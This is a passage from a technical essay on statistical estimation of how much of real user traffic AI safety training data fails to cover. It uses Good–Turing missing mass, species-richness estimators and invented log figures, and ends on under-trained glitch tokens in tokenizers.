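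For embeddings with 384 dimensions, 3^D is about 10^183, which is too large to be useful. But h depends on where the data lie, and real data often vary in far fewer ways than the space allows. Maurer constructs a distribution that no finite-dimensional space can contain, yet for which h never exceeds 5. The h of a single log would also be enough to put a reliable upper limit on its average.

Nobody knows an efficient way to compute h, and Maurer thinks none is likely to exist. Even checking whether h is at least 5 could involve about 8 × 10^27 groups of five requests from the invented log, although the distances would rule out many of them. A quick search might prove that h is large by finding a large group that fits in one ball, but failing to find one would not prove that h is small.

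### Where a figure of 95% came from

*Blind-Spot Mass*, by Pal and colleagues, shows how much these choices matter in practice. It defines the blind-spot mass as

B_n(τ) = the sum of p(k) over all kinds k that occur fewer than τ times in a sample of n.

With τ = 1, the blind-spot mass is the missing mass. Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 for two very different datasets, and argue that practitioners elsewhere should expect similar results.

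The first dataset has 1,674 short stretches of data from wearable motion sensors, covering 12 activities such as walking and falling. For the 95% figure, each kind of input combines an activity, a narrow band of sensor tilt and narrow bands of movement intensity. The second dataset has 275 hospital admissions, which Pal and colleagues group by the first four digits of the main diagnosis code.

The 95% figure for the sensor data depends heavily on the narrow bands. It takes nearly 400 kinds with fewer than five examples each to hold 95% of the 1,674 stretches. If the activities alone were the kinds, the figure would be at or near zero, because Pal and colleagues list counts for five activities and the rarest of these has 122 examples. They also analyse 1,533 stretches from a public dataset, starting with 14 kinds and increasing to 44 and then 78 as they add tilt and intensity. Even with 78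 kinds, the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 could not exceed about 20%.

In the hospital data, the small sample had a similar effect. Only 14 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that occurred at least five times. A sample of 275 can contain at most 55 diagnoses with five or more examples each, so sorting it by detailed diagnosis was likely to produce a high figure.

The result also depends on the threshold of five. Pal and colleagues describe most of these kinds as effectively unseen, but all of them occurred in the data. The calculation uses each kind's share of the sample as its probability, so kinds that never occurred get a probability of zero, and with τ = 1 the result would always be zero. The 95% therefore consists only of kinds that occurred one to four times. It puts almost no limit on the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, because all or none of the 261 admissions with rarer diagnoses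 could be singletons.

A better estimate of B_n(τ), based on Good and Turing's formula for kinds that occur r times, is the share of the sample in kinds that occur at most τ times. For the invented log, this gives 1.2% at τ = 1 and 2.2% at τ = 2, while the method in *Blind-Spot Mass* would give 0% and 1.2%.

A larger dataset gives a much lower figure. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, applied the same measure to 1,595,923 events in a company's purchasing records. Increasing the number of kinds from 42 to 668 raised the blind-spot mass at τ = 200 from 0.04% to 1.08%. At τ = 1,000, it was 4.6% with 668 kinds and 12.5% when they also split each kind by the step that came next, making 3,262 kinds. The 95% figure comes from two small datasets that were finely divided, and it gives no reason to expect a similar figure for a language model.

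### False singletons

These estimates all assume that requests are sorted correctly. When the sorting program labels a familiar request as a new kind, it creates a false singleton and raises the estimate. If this happens to 0.5% of requests, the estimate can't fall much below 0.5%, no matter how large the log gets.

Biologists who identify microbes from their DNA know this problem well, because a reading error can make a known species look like a new one. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, proposed a correction that ignores the observed singletons. It estimates their true number from N₂, N₃ and N₄, the numbers of species that occur two, three and four times:

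2N₂²/(3N₃) + 2N₂ · [N₂/(3N₃) − N₃/(4N₄)].

In a sample of 9,988 virus sequences from pig faeces, the correction reduced the number of singletons from 8,025 to 2,831. With the surplus singletons also removed from the sample size, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 80% to 59%.

The correction could do harm if applied to user requests. If a log's counts exactly followed the power law that roughly fits the invented log, with α = 0.2, the formula would reduce 12,000 singletons to about 7,200, even if all of them were genuine. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data*, a study of insect diversity, also had to adapt the method because it could give negative results on very sparse data.

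Another check is to track the number of singletons as the sample grows. In Chiu and Chao's 2,000-species simulations, the true number eventually fell, but the observed number kept rising when the error rate was 10%. With a power-law tail, the true number also rises, but more slowly. For α = 0.2, doubling the size of the log adds about 15% to the true singletons and doubles the false ones.

A laboratory can also reread a few hundred singletons, which biologists often can't do. If a fifth of the singletons in the invented log belonged to existing kinds, the estimate would fall from 1.2% to about 0.96%. The opposite mistake, filing a new kind of request under an old one, makes the estimate too low, and rereading singletons won't reveal it. A classifier with a fixed list of categories makes this mistake whenever a new kind appears, because it can only assign requests to categories already on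 the list.

In small samples, a single sorting mistake can change the estimate substantially. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answers the same question about oil producers 15 times. Eight answers name Saudi Arabia, two name Iran, two name Kuwait, and Russia, Qatar and Iraq are named once each. Those three singletons out of 15 answers give an estimate of 20%. Wrongly merging Qatar with Iraq would lower it to 7%, and wrongly separating the two Kuwait answers would raise it to 33%.

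Vipulanandan and colleagues address this fragility by adjusting the estimate toward 50%. The adjustment is stronger when singletons make up more of the observed probability, but its strength does not depend on the sample size, so the method suits small samples better than large ones. With their settings, it would raise the estimate for the invented log from 1.2% to about 1.25%, an increase of more than three times the typical error.

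### Reporting several distances

Since no single value of r is correct, a laboratory should report coverage estimates for several values, each with the result of the behaviour test at the same distance. Cheema and colleagues similarly reported the error rate of their matches for thresholds from 0.70 to 0.99. A report on the invented log might look like this, with distance defined as 1 minus cosine similarity and all numbers invented.

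| Distance r | Requests with no neighbour within r | Estimated missing mass | Neighbouring pairs with different safety verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800,000 | 80% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 90,000 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 12,000 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 | 300 | 0.03% | 1.9% |

If the model is safe on 99% of requests, random pairs get different verdicts about 2% of the time. At a distance of 0.6, neighbours get different verdicts almost as often as random pairs do, so the 0.03% figure means very little. At a distance of 0, identical requests still occasionally get different verdicts because the model chooses its words partly at random, and the 80% mostly reflects wording differences that don't affect safety. The middle rows are more informative, and the choice between 1.2% and 9% depends on how much disagreement among neighbours the laboratory will accept.

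Reporting four estimates also requires a wider margin of error. The 95% margin of 0.9 points applies to one value of r chosen in advance. For 95% confidence that all four estimates are within their margins, the margin has to be 1.8 points. This wider margin remains valid even if the laboratory picks the row it prefers after seeing the results.

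## Choosing the sample: training data or real use

After a laboratory decides what counts as one kind of input, it must choose whose inputs to count. The Good–Turing estimate always concerns the next item from the same source as the sample. A laboratory might sample the safety training data, since it wants to know what they lack. Annotators, red-teamers (people who try to provoke failures) and language models wrote those data, so the result estimates how often these writers would produce something new if they kept writing, not how often users would.

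The religious and regional set in *Jais 3* illustrates the problem, because the estimate depends on whether the prompts have variants, not on what Arabic speakers ask. The set has 1,761 prompts, each with twelve variants. If a prompt and its variants count as one kind, there are no singletons before any filtering, and the estimate is 0%. Without the variants, every prompt would be a singleton, and the estimate would be 100%.

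### Safety data and a usage log

A laboratory with a random log of real requests doesn't need the Good–Turing estimate to find the uncovered mass. It can use the fraction of logged requests that safety training didn't cover, which is 3.1% in the invented log. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* that such a fraction is accurate when the samples are fresh.

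Using the standard formula for a proportion, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(0.031 × 0.969/1,000,000), or about 0.03 percentage points. A log of 10,000 requests would still give a margin of only about 0.34 points. Repetition in the safety data doesn't affect the estimate, because the calculation only uses whether each kind of request is present.

### What would remain after training on the log

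Suppose the laboratory adds one example of every uncovered kind of request in the invented log to its safety data. That would take at most 18,000 new examples. The uncovered mass would then be the total probability of the kinds absent from both the original safety data and the log. A plain proportion can't measure this, because every request in the log would be covered.

The laboratory can again leave out one request at a time and check whether its kind occurs in the safety data or among the other 999,999 requests. If it occurs in neither, the request would have been uncovered even after training on the rest of the log. This happens only for singletons that are absent from the safety data. The invented log has 9,000 of them, so the estimate is 0.9%.

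The algebra is the same as for the missing mass, except that the sums leave out the covered kinds, so the bias still lies between 0 and 1/n. Results from Feldman and colleagues imply that the mean squared error is at most 3.5/n for any distribution, so the typical error for a million requests is at most 0.19 percentage points. The earlier error formula for a particular distribution, applied only to the uncovered kinds, gives about 0.01 percentage points.

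Training on the log would therefore remove about 2.2 of the 3.1 percentage points, leaving 0.9%. This is lower than the log's missing mass of 1.2% because the safety data already cover the kinds that the other 3,000 singletons belong to.

Both calculations fail if the laboratory used the same log to write its safety data. If it had written an example for every uncovered kind in the log, both counts would be zero, although the true uncovered mass would be about 0.9%. Feldman and colleagues prove that the restricted singleton count can be wrong when the sample determines which kinds count as uncovered, even if the plain proportion for those kinds is accurate.

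If the log only weakly influences the choice of region, it adds little error to the estimate. Their bound on the mean squared error grows in proportion to I + 1, where I is the mutual information between the region and the log. It measures how much the choice of region reveals about the log. If a laboratory uses the log only to decide which of twenty policy categories to report, I is at most ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is at most four times as large as for a region fixed in advance. Thousands of examples written from the log reveal far more about it. The simplest remedy is to write examples from one log and measure coverage on another.

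### Safety data without a log

A laboratory can't estimate the uncovered mass from its safety data alone, because it also depends on what users ask for. For the same safety data, the uncovered mass is 0% if users ask only for things the data contain, and may be 100% if they ask only for bread recipes. Kaur likewise argues that a test run with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in real use without an assumption that links the test prompts to that use.

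Machine learning theory usually assumes a link between training data and real use. Roos, Grunwald and colleagues (2005), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, studied the off-training-set error, a classifier's error rate on inputs absent from its training sample. The ordinary error rate also includes inputs that repeat a training example. The two rates differ by at most the sample coverage, the probability that a new input repeats one from the training sample.

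Roos and colleagues then put an upper bound on the sample coverage by counting repeats in the sample. If a large sample contains few repeats, new inputs will seldom match ones already in it, so the two error rates must be close. For the Adult dataset, with 32,562 rows and 25 repeats, they differ by at most 9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. For Letter Recognition, with 20,000 rows and 1,332 repeats, the bound is 65 points, which is too loose to be useful.

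This method requires the training examples and the test cases to be independent draws from one distribution. Safety data don't meet that condition, and a shortage of repeats may only mean that someone deleted the duplicates. A simpler inequality in the same paper does carry over if a log is available:

error rate on uncovered inputs ≤ overall error rate / uncovered mass.

With an uncovered mass of 3.1%, the failure rate on uncovered requests could be up to 32 times the overall rate. A model that fails on 0.1% of all requests could therefore fail on as many as 3.2% of the uncovered ones.

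Kaur compared two public collections of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a log of a million conversations on a free website. She measured similarity with weighted word counts and with neural embeddings. The average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18 by word counts and 0.19 by embeddings. The average similarity between benchmark prompts and user queries was less than a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

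These averages show that the benchmarks are narrow, but they do not measure coverage, which would be the share of the 9,089 queries that have a benchmark prompt within a chosen distance. Prompts on any one subject are more similar to each other than to general conversation, and ordinary questions about code may be just as unlike ordinary questions about cooking.

Kaur also measured distances between whole distributions. The benchmarks were 0.014 to 0.022 apart from each other and 0.014 to 0.020 from the user queries. By this measure, ordinary use is no farther from either benchmark than the benchmarks are from each other. The result is still evidence against using either benchmark in place of a log of user queries. Kaur stresses that it applies only to ordinary use. Deliberate attackers may well send prompts that resemble the benchmarks.

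OpenAI has tested how the choice of sample affects forecasts of failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted several types of misbehaviour. They compared the results with those from a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Of 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, and the selected prompts did so in 7.

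Both sets of prompts came from real users, so the difference plausibly reflects how OpenAI selected them. For GPT-5.4, however, forecasts based on the random conversations were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

Written test sets are more useful when their results are weighted by how often each kind of query appears in a log of real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) combines the results for each category of harm with that category's frequency among user queries. Sexual content and violent or extremist content had similar refusal rates, but users were expected to be exposed to sexual content about ten times as often because they asked for it more.

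### Duplicates and dependent requests

The calculations so far treat logged requests as independent draws. When people repeat their own questions, the requests aren't independent and the estimate can be too low. Suppose five people each ask about a different subject. All five requests are singletons, so the Good–Turing estimate is 100%. Each person then asks the same question again in different words. The log now has ten requests and no singletons, so the estimate is 0%, although the next person is just as likely as before to bring up a new subject.

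Public logs contain a lot of repetition. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) removed apparently automated prompts from the English part of *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, cutting it from 777,000 conversations to 295,000. One prompt, an instruction to write a single dot and wait, occurred almost a thousand times.

*WildChat* (2024) is another public log, collected by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for their transcripts. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one template in 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that filtering out frequently repeated phrases cut the English conversations in a later, larger release from 1,016,665 to 247,830.

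If a single script sent 81,000 of a million requests, it could change the uncovered mass by 8 percentage points, far more than the nominal margin of 0.03. Those requests belong in the log if the question is about all traffic, but they reveal little about what people ask.

Deleting every duplicate would make the estimate less accurate. If the laboratory kept one request of each kind in the invented log, all 60,000 remaining requests would be singletons, and the estimate would be 100%. The Good–Turing estimate depends on the repeats that arise when different people independently ask for the same thing.

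Most requests in a small random sample of heavy traffic come from different people and conversations. Suppose 100 million people each send ten requests in a day, and the laboratory keeps one request in a thousand. It gets a million requests, and for each one, the chance that the sample includes another from the same person is less than 1%. The public logs are closer to complete records of smaller services. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* averages nearly five conversations for each of its 210,479 users, and the million conversations in *WildChat* contain more than 2.5 million turns.

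*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) shows how to correct for dependence in a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on earlier ones only through the item just before it. In one of the paper's simulations, each item had a 50% chance of repeating the previous one and was otherwise drawn at random from a set of equally likely kinds. The set had 1.2 times as many kinds as the sequence had items. For a long sequence, the missing mass is about 66%, but the Good–Turing estimate is only about 16%. Making the sequence longer doesn't fix the underestimate, because the share of immediate repeats stays the same.

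Their remedy is to remove each tested item together with a window of neighbours on both sides, instead of removing it alone. They count the item as new if its kind does not occur in the rest of the sequence. In the simulation above, the error began to shrink as the sample grew once the window extended seven items each way.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the mixing time, which is roughly the number of steps before the chain's state no longer depends on where it started. A sequence of n items is about as informative as n divided by the mixing time independent items. With a mixing time of 100, a million requests would be about as informative as 10,000 independent ones, and the typical error would be roughly ten times larger than with a million independent requests.

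Dependence doesn't always cause this much error. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* (1996) tested the Good–Turing estimate on running text, found that it was not exactly accurate, and suggested that dependence between successive word sequences was the reason. But when Pananjady and colleagues took passages of 600 to 19,200 words from *A Tale of Two Cities*, every window size they tried gave similar errors. Repetition is more common in real use, where dissatisfied users often repeat a request, than in Dickens, who seldom repeats a word immediately.

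In a busy log, the neighbouring requests mostly come from strangers, so a window in time would remove the wrong ones. The equivalent is to leave out a whole user. The laboratory removes all of one person's requests, counts those whose kinds no longer occur in the log, and repeats this for everyone. The estimate is

(number of requests whose kind only one user sent) / n.

If every user sends one request, this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. Otherwise it estimates how often a new user's requests will be of new kinds. Suppose the invented log were a complete record of a small service, and that 3,000 of the 5,000 kinds that occur twice came from one person each, while every more common kind came from several people. The 6,000 requests of those 3,000 kinds would be added to the 12,000 whose kinds occur only once, so the estimate would rise from 1.2% to 18,000/1,000,000, or 1.8%. To find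 what would remain after training on the log, the laboratory would count only requests of kinds absent from the safety data.

The margin of error should also treat each user as one unit. A standard method, the jackknife, recalculates the estimate with each user left out in turn and derives the margin from how much the results vary. When every user sends one request, it gives a typical error of 0.015 points for the invented log, the same as the earlier formula. The bootstrap, a popular alternative that draws users at random with replacement, is risky here because it often draws the same user twice. If the copies count as different people, that user's singletons no longer count as singletons.

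A simpler correction works for the plain proportion of uncovered requests. Kaur applies it to test prompts written from shared templates, and it works equally well for requests grouped by user. It divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of requests per user and ρ is the correlation between requests from the same user. With five requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.4, and the margin on the 3.1% grows from 0.034 to 0.040 percentage points. The formula corrects too little when a few users or scripts send most of the requests.

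All of these methods require knowing which requests came from the same person. *WildChat* provides only hashed IP addresses, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) warns that these identify people far less reliably than account logins and cookies do. One person with three addresses would look like three people who independently sent the same kinds of request.

### Drift and new products

A log covers only the period in which the laboratory collected it, and use changes over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) found that later prompts tended to be longer and less casual, and to contain explicit instructions about format. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual users brought a steadily wider range of topics to ChatGPT over time, including more questions about health and mental health. A kind of prompt that was rare in the log can therefore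 become common even without new users.

Williams and colleagues found that forecasts of misbehaviour based on recent OpenAI traffic differed from the rates in use by an average factor of 1.75. For forecasts based on *WildChat*, a public log from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. An old public log is therefore still informative about failure rates in ordinary chat, but much less so for models that use tools and carry out long tasks. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), errors for the six types of misbehaviour most relevant to such tasks were about 37 times larger than for the other types.

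A laboratory can check for drift by comparing logs from two periods. If the invented log came from January, the laboratory would forecast that 0.9% of February requests will be of kinds absent from both the safety data and the January log. If the actual figure is 1.5%, the difference is too large to be sampling error in logs of a million independent requests. Either use has changed or the January requests were less independent than the laboratory assumed.

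A new product can quickly change the uncovered mass. Suppose a laboratory releases a coding agent that soon receives 10% of all requests, and nothing else changes. The other 90% contribute 0.9 × 3.1%, or 2.8 percentage points, and the agent's requests can add from 0 to 10 points. Until the laboratory logs some of the agent's requests, it knows only that the uncovered mass is between 2.8% and 12.8%.

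The same arithmetic applies to existing traffic that is missing from a log. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts, requests from other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data. A laboratory with a log like that would have a good estimate for the conversations in the log but would need separate samples for the rest.

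## Predicting what more data would cover

A laboratory with a log of a million requests may want to predict how many new kinds of request a second million would contain, or how far the missing mass would fall. The second million could contain many new kinds and still lower the missing mass by only a small amount, because many unseen kinds can together have a small probability.

Efron and Thisted (1976), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, estimated how many words Shakespeare knew but didn't use in his known works. Those works contain 884,647 words in total and 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear only once. Efron and Thisted concluded that he knew at least 35,000 more, so the works may contain less than half of his vocabulary. But by the Good–Turing estimate (14,376/884,647, or 1.6%), only about one word in sixty of a newly found play would be new.

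### A lower limit on the number of unseen kinds

The statistician Anne Chao published a simple estimate of the number of unseen kinds in 1984. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, recommends it for fuzzing, which is automated software testing. If N₁ kinds occur once and N₂ occur twice, the estimate is

N₁²/(2N₂).

For the invented log, this is 12,000²/(2 × 5,000), or 14,400 unseen kinds in addition to the 60,000 observed.

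The estimate compares unseen kinds with singletons. The 12,000 singletons in the invented log have an estimated total probability of 1.0%, an average of 0.83 in a million. If unseen kinds were equally common, 14,400 of them would make up the missing mass of 1.2%. Unseen kinds are on average no more common than singletons, so there should be at least 14,400.

The proof is short. Suppose a kind has an expected count of λ in the log. With a large log, it occurs zero times with probability e^(−λ), once with probability λe^(−λ) and twice with probability λ²e^(−λ)/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that

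(Σ λe^(−λ))² ≤ Σ e^(−λ) · Σ λ²e^(−λ).

The left side is the square of the average N₁, and the right side is the average number of unseen kinds times twice the average N₂. Dividing both sides by twice the average N₂ gives Chao's formula as a lower limit on the average number of unseen kinds. The limit is exact when all kinds are equally likely. Because it applies to averages, the estimate from a single log can still exceed the true number by chance.

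The limit can be far too low. For Shakespeare, who used 4,343 words exactly twice, it gives about 23,800 unseen words. Efron and Thisted estimated at least 35,000 by also using the numbers of words that appeared three to nine times.

### Why there is no upper limit

Suppose users could also send a million further kinds of request, each with a probability of one in a trillion. Their combined probability would be one in a million, so a log of a million requests would contain about one of them on average. The missing mass would rise from 1.2% to 1.2001%, but the number of unseen kinds would rise from perhaps 14,400 to more than a million. Efron and Thisted use a similar example with a million very rare words, and the example works for any number of words if they are rare enough.

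Bunge and Fitzpatrick (1993) reviewed the literature in *Estimating the Number of Species* and found the problem "quite resistant to statistical solution" for this reason. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) adds that many families of distributions can fit the same sample, so a good fit does not establish how many species are missing.

An upper limit on the number of unseen kinds requires an assumption about the rarest ones. If every kind of request had a probability of at least one in ten million, a missing mass of 1.2% could include at most 120,000 kinds. Nobody knows of such a minimum for user requests. For ordinary traffic, the missing mass is more useful than a count of kinds because it gives extremely rare kinds almost no weight.

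### The Good–Toulmin series

It is easier to predict how many new kinds a second sample will contain than how many exist. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a formula that alternately adds and subtracts the counts:

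118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75.

For a second sample t times as large as the first, the predicted number of new kinds is

N₁t − N₂t² + N₃t³ − N₄t⁴ + …

*Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) derives this formula. A kind is new in the second sample if it is absent from the first, which has probability e^(−λ), and occurs at least once in the second, which has probability 1 − e^(−tλ). Expanding the second probability as a power series and multiplying by the first gives terms of the form t^i times the probability that the kind occurs exactly i times. Adding these terms over all kinds and replacing the average counts with the observed counts gives the formula.

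For another 100,000 requests, t is 0.1, and the first two terms for the invented log give 1,200 − 50 = 1,150 kinds. The later terms can add at most 43 more.

The series predicts that a second body of work as large as Shakespeare's first would contain 11,430 new words, with a standard error of 178. Fisher's method, which assumes a particular family of distributions, gives 11,483.

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) proves that, up to a doubling of the sample, the series has a worst-case mean squared error at most twice the lowest possible. It also gives the first mathematically justified prediction intervals for the series. At a doubling, the estimated variance is the number of kinds already seen plus the number of new kinds predicted, which makes the 95% margin about 510 kinds for the invented log.

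### Beyond a doubling

When t is 1, each kind in the sample either adds 1 to the prediction or subtracts 1. When t is 2, a kind that occurred 20 times subtracts 2^20, or about a million, and a kind that occurred 21 times adds about two million. The result then depends mostly on whether a few common kinds happened to occur an odd or an even number of times.

Cutting the series off after a few terms stops this but can introduce a large bias. The bias tends to switch between positive and negative as the cutoff moves, so averaging over many cutoffs removes much of it. Efron and Thisted tried this when predicting how many new words would appear in ten times as much new Shakespeare. They predicted 53,867 with a standard error of 702,566 using up to 19 terms, and 45,188 with a standard error of 3,994 using up to nine. But if nothing were known about the distribution, the bias in the nine-term prediction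 could be anywhere from about −134,000 to +9,800 words.

Orlitsky and colleagues worked out how far ahead such averaging can predict. They measure the error as a share of the number of new observations, since each new observation could be a new kind. For any distribution, this error shrinks to zero as n grows if t grows more slowly than log n. If t grows as fast as log n or faster, no estimator can achieve this for every distribution. The proof of this limit relies on the earlier problem of counting all kinds. A prediction far enough ahead would give the total number of kinds, and other work had already shown that estimating this total takes more data than such a prediction would use, even when the probability of the rarest kind is known.

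Log n is about 14 for a million requests and 21 for a billion, so a thousand times as much data extends the range by only half. The limit also leaves out constants, which matter here. With five million further requests, the guarantee for Orlitsky and colleagues' best estimator allows a typical error of roughly 9%, or 470,000 kinds, not counting a constant that could more than double it. The invented log would probably gain fewer than 30,000 kinds from those requests.

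Estimates are usually more accurate on real data than in the worst case. Orlitsky and colleagues could accurately estimate the number of different words in *Hamlet* from a fifth of the play's words. But Eriksson found that error margins for their estimator can be badly wrong. He used 1,000 surnames from the US census to predict how many new ones another 5,000 would contain, and the estimator's nominal 95% intervals contained the right answer in practically none of the trials. Intervals from his own estimator, which he designed to minimise the worst-case error, contained it 94.9% of the time, but only 78% of the time in a test with 5,000 equally likely kinds.

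The range is even shorter if one example of a kind is not enough. *Optimal Prediction of the Number of Unseen Species with Multiplicity* (Hao and Li, 2020) shows that predicting how many kinds will occur at least μ times is possible only up to a range of about (log n)/μ. For a million logged requests and a threshold of five examples, the range is about 3 instead of 14, again ignoring constants.

### Whether another million requests is worth it

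*Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation* (Chao and Jost, 2012) extrapolates the missing mass itself. Its formula assumes that the 14,400 unseen kinds are equally likely, each with a probability of 0.83 in a million. Each kind would then have a probability of e^(−0.83), or 43%, of remaining unseen after a second million requests. The missing mass would fall to 43% of 1.2%, or about 0.52%, and about 8,140 new kinds would appear.

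This is the most favourable forecast consistent with the numbers of singletons and pairs. If the unseen kinds differ in probability, the second million will mostly pick up the more common ones, and the rest will take longer to find. For comparison, Eriksson predicts the number of new kinds under a power law as S((1 + t)^α − 1), where S is the number of kinds seen and α is N₁/S, which is 0.2 for the invented log. The missing mass then shrinks in proportion to (1 + t)^(α−1).

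| Size of the invented log | New kinds, equally likely | New kinds, power law | Missing mass, equally likely | Missing mass, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 million | 1,150 | 1,150 | 1.10% | 1.11% |
| 2 million | 8,140 | 8,920 | 0.52% | 0.69% |
| 10 million | 14,390 | 35,100 | 0.0007% | 0.19% |

The two forecasts nearly agree for a slightly larger log and differ moderately if the log doubles. At ten million requests, the missing masses they predict differ by a factor of almost 300, although both assumptions fit the rare kinds in the log fairly well. For a doubling of Shakespeare's works, the same two methods predict about 10,790 and 11,720 new words, while the full series predicts 11,430.

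The laboratory mainly cares about how much would remain uncovered after it trained on the log. Training on the first million requests would leave about 0.9% uncovered. If the remaining kinds thin out at the same rate as the rest, also training on a second million would cut this to between 0.39% and 0.52%. Three quarters of the singletons in the log are absent from the safety data. If the same is true of the new kinds, the laboratory would need about 6,100 to 6,700 more examples.

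The second million would therefore reduce the uncovered share by about 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the first. For a service with a billion requests a day, that is still four to five million requests a day. Whether the second million is worth collecting also depends on how dangerous those requests are.

Doubling a sample can raise coverage more in one place than in another. Chao and Jost compare beetles from two sites in Costa Rica. At an old-growth site, 237 beetles covered an estimated 65% of the population, and doubling the sample would raise this to about 72%. At a second-growth site, 976 beetles covered 93%, and doubling would add only two or three points. A laboratory with separate logs for different languages or products could make the same comparison. Chao and Jost also propose stopping sampling once coverage reaches a target, instead of fixing the sample size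 in advance.

All these forecasts assume that future requests will resemble earlier ones. Eriksson tested several estimators on messages from a social network and found that they behaved completely differently when the messages were in their original order than when they were shuffled. He suggests using the first part of a dataset to predict the second. A laboratory should do this with its requests in their original order, because shuffling would hide any drift.

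### Estimating what a language model knows

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to the knowledge of language models. Its procedure, KnowSum, asks a model the same question many times, removes invalid answers, and groups different names for the same thing. It then counts how often each item occurs and uses a smoothed Good–Toulmin estimator to predict how many new items would appear if the model gave 100 times as many answers.

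They tested nine models, asking each for 20 mathematical theorems 30,000 times and for 50 human diseases 3,000 times. They checked the theorems against sources such as Wikipedia, and the diseases against a medical database. Four of the results were:

| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
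| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |

ChatGPT-3.5 named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, because fewer of its theorems were rare. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge.

Those totals are much less certain than the counts. Li and colleagues found that their predictions closely matched held-out answers, but only for up to three times as many new answers as old. The table extrapolates by a factor of 100, which is also well above log n (about 13 for the theorems and 12 for the diseases).

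They also report that the estimates level off at around 80 times as many answers, but the formula's estimates would level off however many items remained unseen. The formula uses only items that occurred up to k times, with k between 6 and 10, and the weight on each item approaches a fixed value as t grows (k for singletons).

The formula may also explain some of the low percentages. If every item occurred exactly once, the share seen would always be 11.6% with k = 8 and t = 100. When Li and colleagues tested nine models on 340 biomedical questions and counted the subject keywords linked to correct answers, the models' shares ranged from 10% to 15%.

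The estimate also depends on the prompt. Clearer instructions and requests for longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. KnowSum therefore estimates what a model would eventually produce in response to a particular prompt.

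## Under-trained tokens: a gap in training that can be checked

Nobody has a complete list of the kinds of request that users might send, so nobody can check an estimate of the ones that training missed. A language model's vocabulary is one of the few cases where such a check is possible, because it is a complete list. If each token counts as one kind of input, a researcher can go through all of them and look for the ones that training missed.

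An under-trained token is a vocabulary entry that appeared rarely or never in the model's training. It is called a glitch token if it makes the model behave oddly. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. The model answered sensibly when asked about the game studio "The Nitrome", but wrote about curry dishes when asked about "TheNitrome". With the space, the tokenizer splits the studio's name into the common pieces "Nit" and "rome", whereas "TheNitrome" is a single vocabulary entry.

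*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) says that such tokens are seldom identified. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) introduced the standard method for finding them, and found some in every model they tested.

### How unseen entries get into a vocabulary

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. A program starts with a vocabulary of single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring entries that occurs most often in a large collection of text, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary as a new entry. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the intended size. The developer then trains the model, often on a different and much larger collection. A username that appears often on a web forum can therefore get its own entry but be absent from the model's training data if the developer leaves the forum out.

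Land and Bartolo's results show the effect of such a mismatch. The models below all have vocabularies of about 50,300 entries, and the last column gives the number of entries that failed their test.

| Model | Tokenizer | Under-trained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 175 |
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's | 103 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |

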